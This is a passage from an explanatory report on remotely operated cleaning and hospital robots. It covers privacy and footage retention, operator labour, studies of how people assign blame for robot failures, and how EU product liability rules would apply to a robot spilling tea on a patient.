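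These statements can all be true if the software improved between August and November, or if it handles the vacuuming motions once a person has chosen the room. For making beds and folding laundry, the operator performs the motions and sensors send them to the robot to copy. This is shared control, and a customer watching could not tell whether the operator or the software was moving the arm.

Whether the operator or the software is steering makes little difference to privacy, because the operator watches the whole visit through cameras on the robot's head and wrists. Even if software did more of the work, a stranger would still see inside the home until Tau stops having someone watch. Koch expects to phase out the operators in 2028 or 2029.

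### What Tau keeps

Tau's recordings include unblurred faces, and the company says bluntly, "There is no separate, sanitized copy." Customers cannot opt out of the cameras. Tau told them that recording "is why the service is priced the way it is", so The Gadgeteer concludes that the footage is part of the payment.

Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete it, and for seven years it keeps a record of what the robot cleaned and what went wrong. The terms also give Tau a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage, which continues after the customer closes the account. Once Tau has trained a model on a visit, it cannot remove that visit's effect from the model. Because training is continuous, asking for deletion the same day gives a customer the best chance of keeping the footage out of a model.

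Many people besides the operator may also see inside the home. Supervisors and support staff can look at the footage after a complaint or a safety problem, engineers can use it, and outside firms help to store and process it. A labelling company, whose workers mark what the video shows so that software can learn from it, can view it but not copy it. Tau restricts the live video to an operator station in its own building, but staff can access the stored video from elsewhere, so the operator's live view is better protected than the recordings.

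The two companies offer different protections:

| | NEO | Tau's cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| When an operator connects | When the owner has booked and approved a session | At every visit |
| Rooms | Owner marks no-go zones | Operator avoids bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer includes them, and any other area the customer rules out |
| Faces | Software can blur them | Recordings show them; Tau promises not to run facial recognition |
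| Sound | Owner can speak to the robot | Microphones off; operator can speak |
| How people know about the operator | Lights on the robot | Terms and website |
| Footage | Trains 1X's software | Trains Tau's software |

Tau's rule about sound protects customers more than it may seem to, because a conversation can reveal a diagnosis or a quarrel that a picture of the kitchen would not. The rule also keeps Tau clear of California's law against recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. However, a customer who wants the robot to stop can't count on the operator hearing them shout.

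### Leaks and hackers

Footage recorded by robots in private homes has leaked before. Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?* recounts how iRobot, the maker of Roomba robot vacuums, collected video from the homes of people testing its products and sent it to contractors abroad for labelling. In 2020 at least 15 sensitive images ended up in contractors' private Facebook groups, including one of a woman on the toilet and others of young children. iRobot maintained that the testers had agreed to the recording, and labels on the machines said that video was being recorded, but some testers felt that they had not agreed to this.

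Those vacuums had no remote operator. Their images leaked because people had to label them, and a fully autonomous robot that learns from its customers' homes needs labelled images too. Removing the operator therefore solves only part of the privacy problem. Gatsby, a competitor, says it completed a fully autonomous humanoid clean in San Francisco in May 2026, at $150 a visit, five times Tau's launch price. Customers who pay more to avoid an operator still have reason to ask where the video goes.

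Remote operation adds a risk of its own. *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, covers similar data collection by the vacuum maker Ecovacs. A reader replied with a 2020 blog post about the company's vacuums, which proposed running the AI on the machine, offline, to prevent leaks. A teleoperated robot cannot work offline because its operator needs live video and a live connection to its arms, and anyone who breaks into that connection could see the video and control the arms.

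In 2024 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that hackers had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in several American homes and shouted racial slurs through the speakers. Hackers can do little with a vacuum beyond filming and shouting, but they could make a humanoid turn on a tap or open a front door. When CBS News asked about security, Koch said Tau has "full control" of its data because it built the cameras, networking and computers itself. That removes some outside suppliers, but it also makes security depend on the defences a small company with eight robots can build.

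### People who did not book the robot

The adult who books a Tau visit accepts the terms, but the robot also films the faces of flatmates, children and visiting neighbours who have not accepted them. Anyone present can stop the visit. This protects a flatmate who knows about it, but not a six-year-old or a neighbour who thinks the robot runs by itself. The customer also has a reason not to mention this option, since they lose the fee if someone stops the visit, unless Tau chooses to refund it.

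NEO raises the same difficulty more often because it is always in the home. The owner approves a session, but a guest may arrive halfway through. The lights would help only if the guest knew what they meant, and few guests would. A spoken announcement at the start of each session, repeated when someone new comes into view, would reach more people, but it would also be a nuisance, which may be why a company would rather use a light.

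Humanoids could also injure children. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the robots are heavier than they look and can thrash about when they try to get up after a fall. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he said. Koch replied that Tau's operators watch for people who come too close and can make the robot lie down on the floor. Tau therefore relies mainly on the same operators who intrude on a family's privacy to keep the family safe, and blurring people out of the picture would make that harder.

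Officials have paid more attention to safety than to privacy. KQED describes a proposal for a California county to require permits for humanoid robots so that it could track where companies use them. The official behind the proposal hopes the permits will help the county judge risks such as job losses and fires.

### Is an operator like a cleaner?

Households already let in strangers such as cleaners, who see unmade beds and bills. Cleaners often have their own key and work with nobody else at home. By this reasoning, a remote operator is one more worker, and in some ways a safer one. They can't pocket a ring or overhear a phone call, and Tau's customers have to be in the flat the whole time.

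Comparing a remote operator to a cleaner works well for the live view. An operator who sees a messy bathroom for ten minutes learns no more than a cleaner would, and probably less, because the operator is busy steering the robot. People who are comfortable with cleaners have little reason to be alarmed by the live view.

The comparison with a cleaner fits the robot's recordings poorly, because a cleaner forgets most of what they see and nobody else can look through their memory. Goldberg gives the example of receipts and bills. A cleaner might glance at them, but a head camera captures them in a form that someone can enlarge a year later. A cleaner with a phone could take photographs too, but most people would dismiss a cleaner who filmed every visit and sent the film to a labelling firm. One break-in at a robot company could also expose all of its customers, while a dishonest cleaner can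 betray a dozen households.

A remote operator sees the customer without being seen, whereas a householder can watch a cleaner, notice what they look at, and get to know them over the months. Patients in the mock Ebola ward trusted an operator more when they could see that person, and the robot café in Tokyo shows customers a picture and a nickname for the operator. Tau names its robots instead of its operators, so a regular customer can get used to "Chelsea" without knowing whether the same person was operating the robot last week.

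Tau could easily test whether this matters. It already records which customers let the robot into their bedrooms and which ask to have the footage deleted, and both measure trust in the operator better than a questionnaire would. It could show half of its new customers the operator's name and photograph. If that raised the share who let the robot into their bedrooms from 30% to 50%, about 93 customers in each group would be enough to detect the difference, roughly as many as Tau's first few months would have supplied.

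### Less picture, or more control

*The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, published in 2015, anticipated some of this a decade before anyone could buy such a robot for their home. It describes a tradeoff in which showing the operator less visual detail gives the household more privacy but makes the operator's job harder. Butler, Huang and colleagues ran two surveys on how people felt about being seen by an operator, and an experiment in which operators did a task with different filters over the video.

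People wanted protection from operators and preferred some filters to others. For certain tasks, Butler and colleagues found a filter that protected the household reasonably well and still let the operator do the work. This suggests matching the filter to the chore, since an operator needs to see shapes and distances to pick socks off the floor but legible text to sort the post. A robot could show the operator a sharp picture around its hands and a coarse one everywhere else.

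NEO's blurring is a modest version of filtering the operator's video. The 2015 experiment by Butler and colleagues weighed privacy against the operator's performance, but Tau has another reason not to filter. It also wants detailed footage for training, and filtered footage would be less useful. A company could show its operator a blurred kitchen and still store the sharp video, but this would protect customers only from the operator they know about, not from anyone else who can see the recording.

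For *"Is It Always Watching? Is It Always Listening?"*, published in July 2025, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about social robots at home. Interviewees worried about both the recording itself and what a company could infer from it. They expected physical controls and a clear sign when the robot was collecting data. The sample is too small to establish how common each worry is. A physical lens cover would meet the first expectation better than a setting in an app, but an operator cannot clean with the lens covered.

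In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (September 2025), Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven asked 200 people online about a robot that coaches users on their well-being and so learns sensitive things about them. They varied whether the robot explained how it used this information and whether users could control that use. Giving users control significantly raised both trust and the sense that the robot handled privacy appropriately, but the explanation had no significant effect.

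If this carries over to cleaning robots, Tau has concentrated on what helps less, explaining nearly everything but letting customers decide only which rooms the robot enters and whether to request deletion afterwards. 1X lets the owner decide whether and when an operator connects. This also fits the American survey, in which people felt less in charge of a household robot run by a third party than of an autonomous one, since a session the owner has booked and approved feels less like somebody else's decision. However, the coaching robot had no operator, and the participants only imagined using it.

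The finding warrants caution even if it holds, because Nilgar and colleagues measured people's sense of privacy, which a company can easily improve. A 1X owner who has drawn a no-go zone around the bedroom may relax and leave a medical letter on the kitchen table, in view of a camera whose footage 1X uses for training. Tau's customers have less control, but after reading its website they are probably more likely to put the letter away.

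### The people in the headsets

1X and Tau ask customers to trust operators they know little about. 1X uses its own employees, and Tau's operators work at stations in the company's building, wearing virtual-reality goggles. One trained operator controls each robot for the whole visit, so a household that books two robots has two people looking around the home. Neither company has said much publicly about operators' pay, shifts or vetting, which many people would ask a cleaning agency about first.

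Remote operation is physical work. To make a bed, the operator goes through the motions of making one, without feeling the sheet. Weinzierl defends Tau partly by arguing that cleaning has high turnover and a high risk of injury, and a remote operator does avoid the chemicals and the kneeling on hard floors. But the operator was presumably exposed to the same heat that shut down the equipment on the reporter's first visit.

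Tau also records every motion the operators send to the robot, and uses those motions and the video to train the software that is meant to replace the operators by the end of the decade. The MIT Technology Review reporter pointed out that human cleaners may lose work to the same software. In an earlier investigation, in February 2026, the magazine argued that companies conceal how much human labour goes into humanoids, with NEO as one of its main examples. AI Productivity's *Humanoid Robot Demos Conceal Widespread Remote Human Control* summarises the investigation. The magazine's criticism doesn't fit Tau well, since its terms state plainly that a person is in control, but most customers will never learn anything more about that person.

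The operators at the burger restaurant in Harajuku got much of their satisfaction from customers who thanked them or waved. A Tau operator can see a wave but cannot hear thanks, and a customer who says thank you will probably be thanking Chelsea. The lack of audio is meant to protect the customer, but it also prevents the operator from hearing that someone is frightened or that a child in the next room is calling for help.

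Tau is still small enough to choose its operators carefully. Koch wants 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027, about 70 times the average pace of the first three months. If each cleaning takes two robots an hour, with one operator per robot, that would require 50 full-time operators working without breaks. Tau will have to hire quickly or have each operator watch several homes at once. Either would change what customers agreed to, since Tau now promises them a trained person who watches only their robot.

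## Who is held responsible when a remotely operated robot causes harm

Tau's robots knocked things over in a reporter's home, but nobody was hurt, and the reporter knew which company to complain to. Responsibility for an injury is harder to assign. If a robot scalds a patient, the fault may lie with the operator, the operator's employer, the hospital that brought in the robot or the firm that wrote its software. Patients may also blame the robot itself, as many people in experiments have done.

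### Blaming the robot or the people around it

Kim and Hinds (2006) based the experiment in *Who Should I Blame?* on observations of a delivery robot in a hospital. They varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave more credit and blame to a more autonomous robot, and less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less but blamed the robot no less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

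*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 40 students each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Robovie ran a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize, then miscounted the student's score and refused to pay. Most students argued with it and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) said Robovie was at least partly to blame, though with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from half to 78%. The students held Robovie less accountable than they would a human, but more accountable than a vending machine.

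According to Time, operators in another room were controlling Robovie, and the miscount was planned. The students could not blame operators they did not know about, so the experiment shows that a convincing robot can draw blame away from the people who run it. Kahn and colleagues did not test a second group who had been told about the operators, so the experiment does not show how much of the blame would have shifted to the operators.

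In *Attributing Blame to Robots*, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan gave 164 people written scenarios in which a human and a robot failed at a task, and asked them to divide the blame between the human, the robot and the circumstances. According to the abstract, which Inverse reprints, people blamed a robot without autonomy only slightly more than the circumstances, and an autonomous robot almost as much as the human. According to a press release from NC State, the researchers' university, people usually blamed the autonomous robot when the human was only monitoring it, but the abstract is the more reliable source.

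Experimental results are mixed. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a study of robot errors, cites an experiment in which people held a partner more responsible when they thought it had less agency, whether the partner was a human, a computer or a robot.

The best data on shared control come from cars. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people rated blame for crashes on a scale up to 100. They gave a fully autonomous car 75.56 and a machine that shared the driving with a human significantly less. When one driver wrongly overrode the other and caused the crash, people blamed a human (53.36) and a machine (49.78) about equally. But when one driver failed to correct the other's mistake, they blamed the human more than the machine, although they rated the two as equally competent. If the same holds for robots, an operator who fails to catch a software error would be blamed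 more than software that fails to catch an operator's error.

Service customers also blame people and firms more readily than machines. In scenario experiments about a hotel reception and a restaurant, American respondents held a human employee more responsible for failed service than they held a robot, which suggests that they blame the firm for a robot's failures. Users can also blame themselves. In *Service Robots*, Jörling, Böhm and Paluch found that people felt less in control when a robot was more autonomous, and then took less responsibility for good results but not for bad ones. A patient who asked an autonomous robot for tea and got burned might therefore feel partly at fault for asking.

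### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human with limited control over an automated system can be unfairly blamed when the whole system fails. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators misread the situation and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with the filter that set off the accident.

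Responsibility in the Air France case depends on the certification standards Elish describes, under which an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. Pilots handle sudden takeovers badly, but the standards do not count that as a fault in the autopilot, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially fail.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's autonomous mode had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

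Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to the technician that no dose had been delivered. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Investigators had already traced the cause by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, except from patients who felt pain.

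The idea of a moral crumple zone fits some remote operators much better than others. Under full teleoperation, the operator controls the robot's arm, so it is fair to blame them for steering it into a patient's elbow. The idea fits best under exchanged control, when software hands over the robot at the moment it gets into trouble. The operator then has the same problem as the pilots, but with a worse, delayed view and no sense of touch. If a safety standard treated the handover itself as a success, only the operator would be left to blame.

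People may also blame whoever is near the robot when its operator is elsewhere. On a hospital ward, that is usually a nurse. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends medicines a patient should not take together, and people blame the nurse whose job was to catch the error. Ambulance crews may be blamed in the same way. According to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, a self-driving ambulance may need its crew to treat the patient and supervise the driving at the same time.

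Whether people blame the operator depends on whether they know there is one. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) discusses the worry that AI systems could become "responsibility shields", taking blame that belongs to people. Robovie shielded its operators in this way, and the childlike robots in the Osaka and Kyoto bakeries could have done the same. Customers thank an operator whose name and picture appear on a robot's chest, but they would also think of that operator first after an accident. In fairness to its operators, a company that names them should also explain how much of the robot they control.

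Recordings could make this worse. After the Uber crash, television stations repeatedly showed footage of the driver glancing down, and coverage soon centred on her. In recordings like Tau's, the last ten seconds before an accident would show the operator's hand moving, but only network records could show that the operator was reacting to delayed video.

### A spilled drink on a hospital ward

Suppose a patient with weak hands asks for tea. The hospital rents its robot from a company that also employs the operator, who works in another city. A different firm made the robot and its software. The cup tips as the robot holds it out, and the tea burns the patient's thigh. Such a case is plausible, since a Finnish hospital ward tried out a teleoperated humanoid in 2023. Any of the following faults would look the same to the patient.

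A remote operator glances at another screen and has the robot let go of a cup before the patient is holding it. The operator is at fault if the picture was clear and up to date and a careful operator would have waited. The employer shares the fault if it gave the operator too little training or a camera view in which the cup hid the patient's fingers.

Suppose the network connection slows just as a robot carrying tea reaches a hospital bed. If its arm moves at 25 centimetres a second, a delay of 0.2 seconds lets it travel 5 centimetres before the operator's correction reaches it. A one-second delay lets it travel 25 centimetres, which is enough to push the cup into someone's chest. The operator did nothing wrong unless the screen showed a warning and they carried on. Most of the fault lies with whoever designed an arm that keeps moving when the picture is late, and with the managers who allowed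 it to carry scalding tea over such a connection. The hospital shares the fault if its own wireless network caused the delay.

*A failed software assist.* The operator steers the hand, and software controls its grip. The software misjudged the cup's weight and loosened the fingers. A dropped cup falls 30 centimetres in a quarter of a second, about as long as a person takes to react to something they see, so no remote operator could have caught it. The software maker is at fault, but the car experiments suggest that many people would still blame the operator for not stepping in. That would make this the clearest moral crumple zone of the four cases.

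Poor staffing left the operator looking after four robots, and another one needed help at that moment. If each robot needs a person 15% of the time, at random, then at least one of the other three will need help 39% of the time. With ten robots, the figure is 77%. The operator was logged in to the robot but had the least say in staffing. Whoever decided how many robots each operator handles is responsible, and so is the hospital if it counted on the robot to replace the nurse who would have fetched cold water for the burn.

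These causes can combine. A tired operator controlling four robots is more likely to miss a warning about the connection. If an accident follows, everyone else involved has an interest in blaming the operator.

The same four causes look different if the robot is autonomous.

| Cause with an operator | Equivalent in an autonomous robot | Who is mainly at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Operator let go too early | Software let go too early | The robot's maker, or the hospital if it gave the robot a job it was not sold for |
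| Video arrived late | No equivalent if the software runs on the robot; if it runs in a data centre, a lost connection could freeze the arm halfway | The maker, for not designing a safe way to stop |
| Grip software failed | The same failure, with nobody to take over | The maker |
| One operator for too many robots | Too few nurses near the robot | The hospital |

Removing the operator makes fault easier to assign, since most of it moves to the maker. But it also leaves no operator to apologise to the patient for the spill, and it can make the accident harder to explain. Investigators can ask an operator what they saw and why they let go, but may struggle to find out why a neural network opened the robot's hand.

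### Claims against the employer

Patients will rarely want to sue the operator, who may have little money and whose name they may not know. In England and the United States, an employer is liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. In Germany, the employer can defeat such a claim by proving that it selected and supervised the worker properly, but a hospital is generally liable to patients under contract for the people it uses to care for them.

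Employers' liability works well when the operator makes a mistake. It also covers poor staffing, because the managers' own decision was careless. It works badly for signal delays and software faults, because the patient has to show that someone was negligent, and perhaps no one expected the problem.

The rule also depends on how the company hires its operators. In English and American law, a firm is usually not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor. A robot company could therefore reduce its liability by using operators from an outside agency, perhaps in another country. The patient would then have to sue the agency, or prove that the robot company chose it carelessly. 1X uses its own employees, which is an advantage for customers here as well as for privacy.

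When an autonomous robot harms a patient, there is no employee's mistake for which the employer can be held liable, unless someone was careless in choosing, maintaining or supervising the machine. In this respect, the law favours people harmed by a teleoperated robot.

### Product liability and the new European rules

Under product liability, the patient must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and extends product liability to software, including AI. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

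The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original wording in May, from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". A hospital robot bought in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules.

Each member state also has to pass its own law. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. One private party cannot enforce a directive directly against another, so an Austrian patient burned early next year might have to rely on the old law, which judges would interpret to match the directive as far as they can.

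The directive would treat the four causes of the spilled tea differently:

- The failed grip software is the simplest case. Software counts as a product or a component, and the maker cannot escape by arguing that the fault arose after the sale if it came from an update within the maker's control.
- Network delay is partly covered. The preamble to the European Union's directive says that makers should not answer for shortcomings in internet access, but that a product could be defective if it relies on the internet and becomes unsafe when the connection drops. The same reasoning should cover an arm that keeps moving on an old picture.
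- Operator error is the hardest to place. The directive covers "related services", digital services without which a product cannot perform one of its functions, but not services as such. The link that carries video and commands probably qualifies. The operator's judgement probably does not, because the preamble's examples are all automated, such as traffic data for a navigation system. Until a court decides, a company could argue either way.
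- Poor staffing is not a defect in a product, unless the maker designed and sold the robot for one person to run ten at a time.

The maker can be held responsible even when the operator makes a mistake. According to the preamble, the foreseeable use of machinery includes users losing concentration, so a maker that expects operators to look away for a second may have to design for it, for example by making the robot serve hot drinks only in cups with lids. Courts must also consider the needs of the people the product is for, so the maker of a hospital robot cannot assume that patients have a firm grip. Damages may be reduced if the patient was at fault, but not because a third party, such as an operator from an outside agency, contributed to the accident.

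The directive's rules on evidence may matter most in practice. Once a patient shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant records, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is too complex for the patient to prove the defect or its effect, showing that it was likely may be enough. When a robot records every motion and signal, the court can order the company to disclose the network records as well as the clip of the operator's hand, which protects both the operator and the patient.

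A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability. It also cannot escape liability by staying abroad, since the importer can be held liable as well. A firm that builds robots for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a European version of Tau would be covered. Januschewsky adds that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears, so a patient could claim for a ruined hearing aid or glasses.

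These rules do little for customers who worry mainly about being watched. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data, but its preamble excludes breaches of privacy alone. If an operator saw a patient undressed, or footage from a bedroom leaked, the person affected would have to use data protection law instead.

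The European Union once planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to win compensation from people or companies who had used AI carelessly. It would have helped a patient whose hospital had misused an autonomous robot. The European Commission withdrew the plan. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October, lawmakers from the centrist parties were split over whether to bring the rules back.

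### Does having someone to blame increase trust?

No experiment described here tested whether people trust a teleoperated robot more because a person is responsible for it, though it would be natural if they did. Some experiments come close to testing this. The Academy of Marketing Science's *Why Who Leads a Human–Robot Team Matters* reports that health service customers felt less comfortable and more anxious when a robot led the team than when a human did. They may have wanted someone accountable in charge, or they may have thought a human would do the job better.

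People in the group discussion by Weiss and others felt more secure with a remote operator even though they expected the autonomous robot to do better, so competence cannot explain the feeling. Accountability could explain it, but so could the hope that a person would notice their fear or listen if they asked the robot to stop.

Liability may also not increase trust in the strict sense, because trust, by Lee and See's definition, requires vulnerability. A guarantee of compensation makes people less vulnerable, so they may accept the robot's help without thinking any better of it, much as people lend a car more readily when it is insured. Money is also a poor substitute for not being burned. The better argument for liability is that it gives a company that must pay for every scald a reason to fit lids, limit the number of robots per operator and stop the arm when the video freezes. Users who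 know this have grounds for trusting the company.

Most users probably do not know who is responsible when a robot causes harm. Many patients cannot say whether a surgical robot acts on its own, so few are likely to know who would pay if it failed. Elish also points out that people who blame themselves for an accident may not use their legal rights. The patient who feels silly for having asked for tea is an example.

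A hospital could test the question by having a robot serve lukewarm tea to four groups of volunteers. Half the volunteers would be told that a person was operating the robot and half that it was autonomous. One group in each half would also read a promise that the hospital would pay for any injury. The researchers would record who took the cup from the robot's hand and who asked it to put the tea on the table. If the promise raised the share who took the cup from 50% to 70%, about 190 volunteers in all would be enough to detect the difference. Separate questions about trust in the robot, the operator and the hospital would show which of them, if any, people trusted more because of the promise.
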